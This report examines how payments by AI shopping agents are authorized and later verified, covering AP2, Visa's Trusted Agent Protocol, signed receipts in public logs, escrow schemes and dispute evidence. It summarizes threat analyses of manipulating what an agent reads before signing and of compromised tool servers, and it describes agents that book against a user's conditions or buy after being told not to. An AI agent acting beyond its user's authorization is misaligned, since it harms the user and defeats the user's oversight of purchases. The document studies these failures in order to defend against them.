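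Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* says a merchant can verify both that an agent is legitimate and that it has the user's permission. The evidence of permission is weaker. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, the agent signs the customer and payment data with the same key it uses to sign the web request. Because this signature comes from the agent rather than the user, the merchant learns only that an agent on Visa's list claims to act for this customer. Visa's approval gives that claim some weight.

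| | AP2 | Verifiable Intent | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs for the user | The user's device or the agent's provider | The user's device | Nobody separately; the agent signs |
| What the agent signs | The closed mandates | The final payment and checkout | The web request, customer data and payment data |
| Who verifies | Merchant, credential provider, processor, network | Merchant and card network | Merchant or its web provider |
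| Can it state spending limits? | Yes | Yes | Not in the three kinds of data above |
| Version | 0.2, April 2026 | Draft 0.1, March 2026 | First specifications, for the Visa network |

Companies that support these systems are easier to find than purchases that rely on them. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promised that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into its own agent payment service within months, and included endorsements from Adyen, Checkout.com, Fiserv and Worldpay, among others. The specification was still a draft in late April. Visa's nearly 50 AI partners send agents, so that number doesn't show how many merchants verify the signatures. AP2's sample programs use mock payment providers, and its documentation describes purchases fully delegated to agents as a near-future development.

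The systems may also converge. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is drawing on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent to develop specifications for payments by agents, according to Biometric Update and PYMNTS.

### Recognizing an agent

A hotel can ask for a mandate only if it knows that an agent is making the booking. An agent that fills in the ordinary web form can look just like a customer with a browser. The hotel can't demand a mandate from everyone, because people who book for themselves don't have one. AP2 leaves identifying agents to the shopping protocol it works with. Visa's signatures help the hotel recognize agents that sign their requests, but an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent that didn't sign.

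Amazon went to court to block Comet, a Perplexity agent that shops on Amazon for its users. The companies' public dispute began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). A lower court issued a preliminary injunction against the agent, but the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August 2026. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its claim that Comet had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*.

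The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. It also found that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

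Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them block. That seems too broad, because the decision was about a preliminary injunction under hacking laws. A merchant can still turn away agents it recognizes, as United Airlines plans to do. But if the law treats the agent's visit as the user's own, a merchant can't rely on hacking laws to make an agent identify itself, let alone show a mandate.

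The party that releases the payment credential is better placed than the merchant to know that an agent is paying. A card network that issues a token specifically for an agent knows this even if the merchant's website can't detect it. AP2's documentation also allows for a signal in the payment request to the user's bank that an agent is involved. A credential provider could refuse to release the token without a valid mandate. These safeguards don't cover a user who gives the agent an ordinary card number, because that payment goes through without a special token or a signal.

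### What happens before anyone signs

Mandates protect a purchase from the moment somebody signs, but much of what shapes the purchase happens earlier. The agent reads listings, calls tools and exchanges messages with the merchant's agent, and the mandates include none of this material.

The agent also translates the user's words into limits. If the user asks for a refundable purchase of up to $400 and the agent drops the word "refundable", the confirmation screen shows only the $400 limit, and a user who misses the omission will approve it. A nonrefundable purchase can then pass every later check. AP2 has the agent repeat the task back to the user before the user signs, but people are better at spotting a wrong number than a missing condition.

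In *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues systematically analyzed the security of AP2 version 0.2. They assumed that the cryptography is sound and that everybody follows AP2's rules for signatures and message formats. They required verifiers to enforce the limits in a mandate, but did not assume that those limits match what the user wanted. They still found 48 threats and rated eight of them high in at least one type of system.

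They distinguished five architectures:

- a single agent on each side;
- a single agent on each side, each with its own separate tool server;
- a team of agents on each side;
- a marketplace that stands in front of many sellers;
- a tool server that the buyer's and the seller's agents share.

The last two are particularly relevant to hotels, since many people book through a travel site. The mandate may name the site as the merchant while another company sets the price and cancellation terms, so the user approves a deal with one business but also depends on another that the mandate doesn't name. The agent and the merchant may also get their room data from a shared tool server. If an attacker controls that server, the merchant could check the purchase against the same false data the agent used and find no mismatch.

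The ratings average two scores out of ten, one for the severity of an attack on any software and one for traits that make agents riskier, such as autonomy and the use of tools. The result is then multiplied by 0.97, because the attacks were demonstrations and not real incidents. Manipulating what the agent reads before signing scored 8.3 and 6.5, which gives

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

The high band starts at 7.0. If the team had rated one of the agent traits half a point lower, the result would have been 6.9, or medium. The number eight is therefore less certain than it looks. The scores also assume a system with no defenses beyond AP2, so they don't predict how often a well-run service would fail.

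No complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so the team built a test bed covering all five architectures instead of testing a live service. They used five demonstrations to show that all eight high-rated threats are feasible and to show ways to reduce them. How often such attacks would succeed against a real wallet or hotel is still unknown.

AP2's limits cap the damage a manipulated agent can do, however badly it chooses, but only if someone sets them. Louck and colleagues examined the two shopping agents in AP2's sample code. The agent for users who are away sets an amount range and a list of allowed payees. The agent for users who are present leaves the limits empty, and an empty list produces no violations. A present user needs limits less because they see the final purchase, but their approval is then the only protection.

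### Binding the purchase to the user's authorization

Louck and colleagues showed in experiments that an agent can make a manipulated decision while every mandate remains valid. Their defense, A-VIP, adds checks at three points. It treats the user's signed instruction as a grant of specific powers and tests whether each step stays within them. (Their paper uses the names from AP2's first version, in which the user's instruction is an "Intent Mandate" and the purchase a "Cart Mandate".)

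The first check protects the payment credential. In AP2's sample code, the agent asks the wallet for payment methods by giving a user's email address. This happens before there is a cart, so no mandate covers it. Under A-VIP, the agent gives only the number of its current session, and the system works out from the login which user that is. The agent gets back a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant, and then expires. The researchers used a model checker, a program that searches a formal description of a system for violations, to confirm four rules:

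- The user's identifier never appears in a message that the agent or the merchant can read.
- Only the merchant named in the token can redeem it.
- The cart must match the hash in the token.
- Nobody can use the same token twice.

The second check compares the cart with what the merchant displayed. The shopping agent saves each product's number, price and currency when the listing first appears. A-VIP accepts the cart only if every line matches a saved product and price, the quantity is no higher than the user asked for, the currency is one the merchant displayed, and the lines add up to the total. The payment must also go to the merchant that displayed the product. The cart may include taxes, shipping and discounts as separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the user authorized them. These checks need only comparisons and addition, and the researchers report that the checks rejected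 no legitimate purchases.

The third check concerns spending, because a cart can match the listing perfectly and still contain a more expensive product than the user needed. Under A-VIP, if the user set no spending limit and two products match the request, the agent has to ask before it picks the more expensive one. If the user set a budget, the agent can spend up to that amount without asking. The rule lets the user refuse the more expensive product but doesn't block it. It will also interrupt some people who wanted that product anyway, but they can avoid this by stating a budget.

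All of this runs on an ordinary laptop processor without extra calls to a language model, and is meant to add no more than a few hundred milliseconds. But Louck and colleagues assume that the shopping agent, which saves the listings, is honest. A bank that suspects the operator would have to get the saved listing from the merchant or another outside party.

A-VIP would not have prevented the $385 booking. The booking was within the user's $400 budget, so the agent would not have had to ask the user for approval. The room, the price and the total all matched the hotel's listing. Saving the cancellation terms with the listing wouldn't help either, because the hotel offered the room as non-refundable and the cart would match those terms too.

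## Receipts signed by the other side and kept in public logs

A bank that doubts the operator's account of the $385 booking can ask the hotel for its own record. Figuera turns this into a general system in which every service an agent calls signs a record of what it observed, so neither the agent nor its operator writes the evidence. AP2's merchant receipts use the same idea. Figuera compares the system to Apple's Find My network, where strangers' iPhones report passing a lost AirTag and only the tag's owner can read the reports.

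The protocol is called Sello, after the Spanish word for a seal or stamp. Figuera compared it with seven other receipt systems and found none with all four of these properties: the called service signs the receipt, only the owner can read it, a public log keeps it, and the owner can find it there unaided. The comparison is a little harsh on Signet, the closest rival, because it marks Signet as lacking a signature by the called service, although the paper describes Signet's servers signing their responses with their own keys.

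### From the agent's token to the owner's copy

The "owner" in Sello is whoever deploys the agent and wants to know what it did. In the hotel case this should be the user. The booking would go as follows:

1. The user creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. An issuer puts the public key into the agent's authorization token, the pass that the agent shows to services, and signs the token. The token can also list which logs to use.
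2. The agent sends the token to the hotel with its booking request. The hotel verifies the issuer's signature and reads the user's public key from the token. If the agent had swapped in another key, the signature would fail.
3. The hotel accepts or refuses the booking. It then writes a short record with the type of action, the hashes of the request and the response, the time, and whether the request succeeded, failed or was denied.
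4. The hotel encrypts the record with the user's public key and signs the result with its own key. This is the receipt.
5. The hotel sends the receipt to a public log, which returns a proof that it has added the receipt.
6. Later, the user computes the token's hash and asks the log for every receipt that carries it. For each one, the user verifies the log's proof, looks up the hotel's key in a registry, verifies the hotel's signature and decrypts the record.

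If the operator issues the token, it can name its own key as the owner's, and the user won't be able to read anything. An issuer independent of the operator, such as the wallet that holds the user's card, would be safer.

The bank can't read the receipt on its own either. According to the software's documentation on Pkg Stats' *sello* page, opening a receipt takes the owner's private key or a viewer key delegated by the owner. A user who loses the private key loses access to all past receipts. Figuera suggests that a later version could also encrypt each receipt to a regulator, and the same method should work for a bank. Even a decrypted record contains only hashes of the request and the response, so the bank would still need the booking confirmation to compare against them. The format allows extra fields, and a hotel could put its cancellation terms there.

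The cryptography costs very little. Figuera timed it on an Apple M2 laptop in ten runs of 1,000 receipts.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Creating a receipt (service), median | 0.45 ms |
| Creating a receipt, slowest 1% | over 1.5 ms |
| Verifying a receipt (owner), median | 0.28 ms |
| Verifying 100,000 receipts in a batch | about 32 s |
| Size of a receipt | 467 bytes |

These figures exclude network delay because the test used a mock log inside the same program. A real log can be much slower. Sello uses Rekor, a public log for software signatures, as its reference. Rekor's second version takes a few seconds to respond because it adds entries in batches, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*. In Figuera's solution, the service answers the agent immediately and submits the receipt in the background. That keeps the checkout fast, but a hotel may never submit the receipt if its system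 crashes first or it changes its mind.

### Finding one receipt among a million

A verifier has to recompute a hash chain entry by entry to check it. Public logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree instead, which lets anyone check a single entry with a handful of hashes. The log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The log signs this last hash, called the root.

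With four entries, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the tree is

h₁₂ = Hash(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = Hash(h₃, h₄)

root = Hash(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Suppose the hotel's receipt is entry 3. Its inclusion proof consists of h₄ and h₁₂. The bank hashes the receipt to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get the root. It then verifies the log's signature on this root. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues) prescribes this order. If somebody had changed the receipt, the bank would get a different root and the signature check would fail.

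Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one receipt among about a million needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is

20 × 32 = 640 bytes

Measurements agree with this arithmetic. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (Srivastava, 2026) reports proofs of 320 bytes (ten hashes) for 1,000 events and 512 bytes (sixteen hashes) for 50,000.

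A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown, with every older entry still present and in the same order. The proof is also short, and in an example from Steele and colleagues, six hashes are enough for a log that grew from 20 entries to 104.

A dishonest log could still keep two trees, one with the hotel's receipt and one without, and sign both roots. The user and the bank would each see valid proofs. Independent witnesses guard against this. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after a consistency proof shows that the new tree extends the old one. If the bank accepts only roots that several witnesses have signed, the log can't maintain a second version unless enough of those witnesses help it.

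### Whose clock to believe

As with operator-signed receipts, someone who steals a signing key can backdate a forged receipt. Sello therefore uses the time the log added the entry, rather than the date inside the receipt, to decide whether the theft affects that receipt.

Suppose a thief steals the hotel's key on 1 March, and the hotel revokes it in a change that takes effect on 10 March. On 15 March the thief signs a receipt dated the previous October. The user's software rejects the receipt because it was added to the log after the revocation. The hotel's genuine October receipts remain valid because they were logged in October. Forgeries logged between 1 and 10 March still pass, a gap Figuera acknowledges.

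The log's timestamp is safer than one set by the signer, but whoever runs the log still controls it. In the first version of Rekor, the timestamp comes from the log's own clock and isn't part of the Merkle tree. Sigstore's *Timestamps* warns that it can therefore change without detection. Witnesses can't detect the change either, because they sign only the tree's root.

Rekor's second version relies on separate timestamp authorities to sign the time. It also has built-in witnessing, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. The new version has dropped the search index and the entry type for COSE, the signature format that Sello uses. To use this version, Sello would have to wrap its receipts differently and find another way to search for them. Sello's code doesn't yet verify proofs from a live Rekor log.

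Srivastava tries to do without trusted clocks. The proposed system collects events from all parties in 60-second batches and publishes the root of each batch's Merkle tree on a public blockchain, so the order of the blocks fixes the order of the batches. But within a batch, the system sorts each purchase's events by the times the participants reported. A refund check and the payment that follows it are usually seconds apart, so their order would often still depend on the operator's clock.

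### Receipts that are missing, false or withheld

If an agent deals only with services that don't use Sello, the log stays empty, just as it would if the agent had done nothing. Figuera calls this the most fundamental limitation. He suggests having certain services, named in the token, issue a receipt every few seconds whether or not the agent calls them, so that a gap would be suspicious. The operator could block these receipts, so Figuera would also have some sent directly to the owner. Nobody has built this, and it wouldn't help much with bookings, because regular receipts from one travel site wouldn't reveal a purchase on another.

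The card statement can reveal a missing receipt, just as it can reveal a missing entry in the operator's log. If a hotel normally issues receipts but there is none for a $385 charge, the user at least knows to ask about it.

A service can also sign a false receipt to help the operator. Figuera proposes looking for several witnesses to the same event. A real booking involves the hotel, the wallet and the payment processor, so a receipt from the hotel alone would look odd. Figuera presents this as an extra layer of defense, not a guarantee. It works best for facts that several parties see, such as the amount.

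The refund terms are a harder case because the hotel set them and stands to lose $385 if the user wins. Its signature is independent of the operator, but the hotel is not neutral. A signed receipt from the day of the booking still helps, because it commits the hotel to its terms before anyone complains, so the hotel can't present a different version three months later.

The log may withhold receipts from a search. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the search returned every matching receipt. If a log holds twenty receipts for a token and returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check. Receipts may also be missing by accident, because the search index has gaps or the owner looked in the wrong log.

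Figuera lists three remedies: a signed statement from the log that its answer is complete, several independent logs that all receive each receipt, or a download of the entire log. A download is the most thorough and may be practical, since a million receipts at 467 bytes each take up about 467 megabytes, though a billion would take up about 467 gigabytes. For signed search results, Figuera points to a draft interface from SCITT, an IETF project on transparency logs. The draft lists operations for fetching keys, registering a statement and retrieving a receipt, but none for finding all matching entries.

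Easy searching also weakens privacy. Each receipt has a public label containing the token's hash and the identity of the service that signed. The agent shows the token to every service it calls, and anyone who holds the token can compute its hash. A hotel could therefore look up which rival hotels the agent had contacted with the same token. The receipts' contents would stay encrypted, but a hotel that knows the agent has asked no others may be less inclined to offer a discount. Using a fresh token for each hotel would prevent this.

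### What the hotel saw

The hotel can attest that it received a booking request at a certain time, offered a non-refundable room for $385, and sent a confirmation. This would help the user, because together with the signed instruction it shows that the agent booked the wrong kind of room. But the hotel can't see inside the operator's system, where the refund check runs, so its receipt can't show whether the check ran or whether it was any good.

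That changes somewhat if the operator attached an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof to the booking. The hotel could verify the proof and include its hash in the receipt's extra fields. The receipt would then show that this proof arrived with this booking, though the hotel would still be vouching only for what it received. The log would show that the proof existed by a certain time, which is particularly useful for zero-knowledge proofs because they don't show when the operator ran the check.

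Another company that carried out part of the check can attest to it. In the Proof-of-Guardrail prototype, for example, the safety classifier ran at an outside provider. If that provider issued Sello receipts, the bank could learn from the provider, rather than the operator, that the classifier had received a certain text and returned a certain verdict. The operator would have to give the bank the text to compare with the hash in the receipt and with the hotel's actual terms.

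### Holding the money until the evidence arrives

All of this depends on services taking part. Figuera acknowledges that adoption in 2026 is zero and that no law, customer or business partner gives a service a reason to start. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, that buyers might pay more to services that issue them, or that payment systems could settle only when a receipt exists.

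Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, design a system along the lines of the payment option, which they call "Verify-then-Pay". It works like this:

1. The user approves mandates that state the request, the items and the payment.
2. The money goes into escrow, where a program on a blockchain holds it until certain conditions are met.
3. An agent carries out the task and collects evidence.
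4. A group of validators examines the evidence and has to agree that it is valid.
5. The program pays the agent's wallet if the evidence meets the conditions. If verification fails or time runs out, the user gets a refund.

An agent now has a strong reason to produce evidence, because its payment depends on it. The merchant doesn't have to cooperate, because much of the evidence comes from TLSNotary, a protocol in which a third party helps set up the encrypted connection to a website and can later confirm what the website sent. TessPay would use TLSNotary to record the task assignment and the calls to the AI model and the outside service. If the refund check were one of those model calls, TLSNotary would provide evidence of it too.

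TessPay requires more evidence for larger payments. Below $10, it relies mainly on the agent's authorization token and settles payments in batches. Payments between $10 and $1,000, such as the one for the hotel room, each need their own escrow and full evidence, and take seconds to minutes. Above $1,000, TessPay requires several notaries or a hardware attestation, and may add a waiting period for objections.

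The user no longer has to trust the operator's log, but has to trust the notaries, the validators and whoever wrote the conditions. The validators use a voting method that typically works as long as fewer than a third of them are dishonest or broken. They check only whether the evidence meets the conditions. If the condition is that an order confirmation exists, even honest validators will release $385 for a non-refundable room. Goenka and colleagues leave it to future work to assess whether a result matches what the user meant.

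The TessPay paper reports no measurements and argues for the system's security through four attack scenarios. One of these arguments is weak. The paper says an attacker who took over the part of the system that coordinates payments would obtain only records, because another part holds the keys. But that other part pays out whenever the coordinating part registers a valid proof, so the attacker could register a false one and collect the money without the keys.

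TessPay relies too much on trusted hardware, which it presents as a defense against prompt injection. An agent fooled by a malicious web page is still running the approved program, so it would pass attestation. TessPay currently settles only on blockchains, and support for ordinary payment companies is future work.

*VCAP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for marketplaces where agents hire other agents. The marketplace holds the buyer's money, the seller delivers, and a verifier signs a pass or fail verdict that triggers payment or a refund. If the verifier doesn't answer within the default limit of 30 minutes, the marketplace keeps holding the money and a person decides. Stone notes that a marketplace has a conflict of interest if it also runs the verifier, and recommends a verifier that both sides choose.

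A bank would worry about two details of VCAP. The seller can set a flag that skips the automated check, in which case the seller vouches for its own work. The verifier may also only search a web page for an expected phrase, so a search for "refundable" would succeed on a page that says "non-refundable".

A companion document, Stone's *VCAP-AP2* (2026), links this scheme to AP2. It puts hashes of the AP2 mandates into the agreement between buyer and seller, so that the verdict refers to one authorized purchase. VCAP then issues a signed instruction to release, refund, partly pay or hold the money. The payment company has to confirm that the instruction belongs to this purchase and that nobody has used it before. VCAP can't move money itself, so the instruction has no effect unless the payment company supports the scheme. The document uses the mandate names from AP2's first version, so anyone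 on version 0.2 would have to work out which of the newer mandates to hash.

### Standards and drafts

SCITT is closer to becoming a standard than the other work described here. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe its design in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a log. The log verifies the signature, applies its own published rules, adds the statement and returns a receipt, which it signs to prove that it registered the statement. In Sello, "receipt" instead means a record of what happened, signed by the called service.

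Anyone can verify a SCITT receipt offline, but the receipt, like an ordinary signature, is no evidence that the statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues say that transparency holds dishonest issuers accountable but doesn't stop them. If an operator registered "refund check passed", the bank would know that the operator had made the statement by a certain date, and the operator couldn't quietly withdraw it.

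The documents differ greatly in status. Unlike an individual Internet-Draft, a Proposed Standard has been through public review and has the consensus of the IETF community.

| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SCITT architecture (RFC 9943) | Registering signed statements in a log | Proposed Standard, June 2026 |
| COSE Receipts (RFC 9942) | The format of a log's proofs | Proposed Standard, June 2026 |
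| SCITT interface | How software talks to a log | Approved, awaiting publication |
| VCAP | Escrow and verification of delivery | Individual draft, expires March 2027 |
| VCAP binding to AP2 | Linking VCAP to AP2 mandates | Individual draft, expires March 2027 |
| Sello 0.1 | Receipts signed by the called service | Research paper and open-source code |

The SCITT architecture only gives examples from software supply chains, although it says it would work for other kinds. It doesn't define what a receipt for an agent's payment should contain. In late November, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents, many of them individual drafts about AI agents. One IETF draft would let an agent's hash-linked records go into a SCITT log. Another, "Attested Agent Payment", came closest to covering payments, but since August it has contained only a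 two-page notice that the work has stopped.

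## Checking the evidence after a disputed purchase

Suppose the agent booked the $385 room in October, and in January the user asks the bank for a refund. The bank can ask the companies involved for mandates, receipts, log extracts and perhaps an attestation. Even if everything the bank receives is genuine, the evidence may not form a consistent account of the purchase.

### Accurate records that don't connect

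In August, Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, described a disputed purchase in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

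The records fit more than one explanation. The user may have bought the shirt by hand later, or told the agent to go ahead in a second conversation. The agent may also have used a standing permission that the user granted weeks earlier. The retailer sees a valid login in every case, and the user's instruction "do not buy" stays in the provider's system.

Luitel proposes five links that would join such records:

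1. A verifiable record ties the user's account to a particular agent, time and task.
2. The task has its own limits. For the shirt, these might be 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no passing of purchasing power to another agent.
3. Something verifiable connects the records of all the companies involved.
4. Somebody checks the limits before each action.
5. Nobody can change a record later without leaving a trace.

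For the third link, Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026) describes a random task reference that every request would include and each company would store in its own record. The reference gives no permission by itself. Luitel would make it short-lived and show it only to companies taking part in the task, since even a random number can help companies track a person across services.

The agent's provider would sign the record behind the first link, which helps the bank little if that provider is also the operator in the dispute. The shirt case is simpler under AP2, which requires a merchant to receive a mandate before completing a purchase. An instruction not to buy should produce no mandate, so the retailer would have none to accept.

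### Securing the records

A careful bank would work in this order: secure the records, establish who holds each one, verify the signatures, match the hashes, compare the purchase with the limits, check any attestation, and list what remains unproved. AP2 has rules for some of these steps, but its scope excludes how long anyone must keep the evidence, how to retrieve it, and how a dispute process should use it.

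The bank should ask for copies of the evidence straight away, hash each file on arrival, and note the date. It is easy to forget material that isn't part of the transaction, such as the hotel's terms page, the public keys that the companies currently list, and the guardrail's source code. Merchants can prepare before a dispute. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises retailers to ask their payment providers what evidence of authorization to keep, including whether they will need proof of the agent's identity and of what the customer delegated.

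| Record | Who should have a copy |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | User, operator |
| Checkout Mandate and receipt, with the hotel's signed checkout | Operator's agent, hotel |
| Payment Mandate and receipt | Operator's agent, credential provider, payment processor, card network if it takes part |
| Log of the refund check, any attestation | Operator, and the hotel if the agent sent it along |
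| Approval and settlement of the $385 | User's bank, card network, payment processor |

The signed checkout is the weak point in the evidence because only the hotel and the operator's agent are sure to have it, and the hotel or the operator may lose money if the user wins. It is also the document most likely to contain the refund terms. Neither company can pass off a different checkout as the original, because the Payment Mandate at the credential provider contains the original's hash. But if both lose the checkout, the bank can't recover the terms from the hash.

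According to AP2, an automatic way to fetch the Checkout Mandate would be very useful. The Payment Mandate already has a transaction number that could be used to look it up, but version 0.2 doesn't define how to make the request.

### Signatures, hashes and limits

The bank has to verify each signature with the key that was valid on the day of the purchase, and that key may be hard to find. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a checkout standard that AP2 is designed to fit, companies publish their keys in a file on their own websites. If the hotel has changed its keys since October, the file may no longer list the old one, in which case the bank will need a saved copy.

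The bank also has to check whether the open mandate was valid when the agent used it. Open mandates often expire within hours, so a program that compares the expiry time with today's date would reject nearly every mandate in a dispute. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* requires the receipt to state a time, but not the closed mandate. The receipt's issuer supplies that time, so the bank should compare it with its own record of when it approved the payment.

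AP2 then requires five checks in a dispute:

1. Verify the Checkout Mandate by the rules that the merchant should have applied. These cover the signatures, the hash of the checkout and every limit on what the agent could buy.
2. Recompute the hash from the checkout itself.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt refers to this closed Checkout Mandate.
4. Verify the Payment Mandate by the payment processor's rules, using the checkout hash from the Checkout Mandate.
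5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt refers to this closed Payment Mandate.

If everything passes, AP2 treats the mandates as evidence of what the user and each company saw.

Read literally, these checks don't cover the $400 cap. The merchant's rules include testing the limits on the purchase, but the processor's rules require only that the payment credential fits the checkout. The credential provider is responsible for testing the limits on the payment, and the dispute rules don't repeat that test. A cautious bank would test those limits itself. Besides the limit on the amount, AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a limit that ties the payment to one open Checkout Mandate. The bank should test this limit too, because it keeps an agent from using permission to pay for a hotel room to buy something else.

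A successful Checkout Receipt contains a status, the issuer, the time, the hash of the mandate and an order number. It shows that the hotel accepted the mandate, but not which limits the hotel checked.

If there is an attestation, the bank follows its certificates to the platform's root as of October, compares the measurement with that of the published guardrail, and recomputes the commitment from the booking records. It then writes down which evidence supports each of the operator's claims and what is still missing. This last step is needed because a file can pass every check and still not answer the user's complaint.

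### The $385 room under four conditions

The outcome of the hotel room dispute depends mainly on whether the mandate included the refund condition and whether the operator can produce an attestation. The table covers these one at a time, for cases where every signature is valid.

| Condition | What the evidence establishes | Against whom | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate includes the refund condition | The booking broke a limit that was in place before the agent started shopping | The operator, whose agent signed the purchase, and the hotel, which should have rejected it | Whether the refund check ran, or why the agent chose this room |
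| The mandate has the $400 cap but no refund condition | The booking was within the signed limits, and the hotel sold the room as non-refundable | The user, if the user's own device signed the limits | Whether the user asked for a refundable room, or noticed that the condition was missing |
| A valid attestation shows that the refund check ran and passed the booking | The published program ran on a particular input and let the booking through | The operator, which can't deny the result | Whether the input was right, whether the check was any good, or whether the user consented |
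| There is no attestation | Only what the operator's log states about the check | The operator, if it signed the log; nobody else | Whether the check ran at all |

The user has the strongest case when the mandate includes a refund condition. The bank can then compare the signed limits with the signed checkout, without the operator's log. The hotel's receipt is also evidence against the hotel, because it shows that the hotel accepted a mandate it should have refused.

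If the refund condition is missing, the mandate may count against the user, since it shows permission to spend up to $400 and a purchase for less. It is stronger evidence against the user if the user's device signed it, because the operator can argue that the user saw the limits and approved them. In AP2's sample mandate, however, the agent's provider signs, so a bank would have only the operator's claim about what the user approved. The user's best evidence in response is the original instruction. A chat history in the operator's app comes from the operator's servers, so a screenshot from October is better evidence than a copy that the operator sends in January.

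An attestation may help the user more than the operator. The signed checkout shows a non-refundable room, and the attestation shows a refund check that let it through. If the attestation commits to both the instruction and the checkout, the bank can even narrow down the cause:

- If the user's instruction doesn't match, somebody or something changed it before it reached the guardrail.
- If the checkout doesn't match, the guardrail read something else, such as the hotel's general policy page.
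- If both match, the guardrail had the right material and got it wrong.

A missing attestation proves very little, because the operator may have run the check on an ordinary computer, which can't produce one. It is suspicious only if the operator promised an attestation with every payment.

The user is worst off when the mandate omits the refund condition and there is no attestation. The bank then has a valid permission, a valid payment and two versions of the conversation. Who should bear the loss is a separate question in all of these cases.

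### Grading the evidence

Some records in a disputed purchase are much easier to fake than others. In *RAILS* (2026), de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose a clearinghouse, a neutral body that would decide whether an agent did what it had to do and what should happen to the money. RAILS would account for the differences in reliability by sorting evidence into six classes, from weakest to strongest.

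| Class | What belongs in it | Example from the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | The agent's own unverified report | A note that the room looked refundable |
| SIGN | A statement the agent has signed | The closed mandate |
| WIT | A statement signed by a third party who observed the event | An independent capture of the hotel's offer page |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result | The processor's record of the $385 |
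| ATT | An attestation from protected hardware | Evidence that the refund check ran |
| PROOF | A cryptographic proof of correctness | A zero-knowledge proof that the price was within the cap |

Each class outranks the ones above it in the table, except that WIT and REC are not ranked against each other. A witness (WIT) saw something happen, while a receipt (REC) shows that an outside system processed a transaction. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan see no reason to call either one stronger.

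Before the agent starts, the parties agree on a floor, the lowest class that may support a decision about significant sums. After the purchase, several verifiers, which may be programs or people, each give a verdict and list the evidence they relied on. In the standard version, a verifier's vote has the weight

weight = W × F

W is the verifier's record of reliability. F is 1 if every item the verifier relied on meets the floor, and 0 otherwise, so a single item below the floor cancels the verifier's vote, however strong the other items are. The majority of the weight decides the outcome.

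If the parties set the floor at REC, a verifier that relies only on the processor's record counts, but one that also relies on the agent's signed statement doesn't. A verifier that relies on an independent capture of the offer page doesn't count either, because WIT is not at or above REC. To admit both witnesses and receipts, the parties would have to lower the floor to SIGN, which also admits the agent's signed statements, or add their own class, which RAILS permits.

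The central guarantee is that no financially material settlement relies on evidence below the floor. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan prove this, but they acknowledge that it follows immediately from the definitions. The proof also assumes that verifiers honestly report what they relied on. If a dispute is still unresolved after any escalation, RAILS closes the case without a decision, and someone else has to decide what happens to the $385.

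The guarantee is limited because the classes rank how much trust a record deserves, not whether it resolves the question in dispute. In the room case, the attestation that the refund check passed belongs to the second-highest class, even though the check let through the kind of booking it was meant to stop. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that a verifier can report its evidence honestly and still reach the wrong verdict, and that the parties may have chosen the wrong floor.

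A single floor can exclude useful evidence, such as the hotel's signed checkout. In later work, the same group places a merchant's signature on its own offer in the SIGN class. With the floor at REC, a verifier that relied on the checkout would lose its vote, although no document is better evidence of the terms the hotel offered. RAILS also lets the parties set a minimum for individual items, but the overall floor still applies.

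### What merchants put on record

The later work is *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), by de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues. In October they tested whether 330 merchants, nearly all retailers, published enough information for an agent to decide on a purchase. The test purchase was one item for delivery to a New York address, with a budget 25% above the displayed price. They judged the pages using fixed rules, not a language model.

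Only 18 of the 330 merchants published enough to determine the all-in total, with tax and shipping. Another 178 did not; the missing information concerned tax in 137 cases and shipping in 41. The rules produced no verdict for the remaining 134, for example because the page was unreadable. The 18 merchants are about 9% of the 196 with a verdict.

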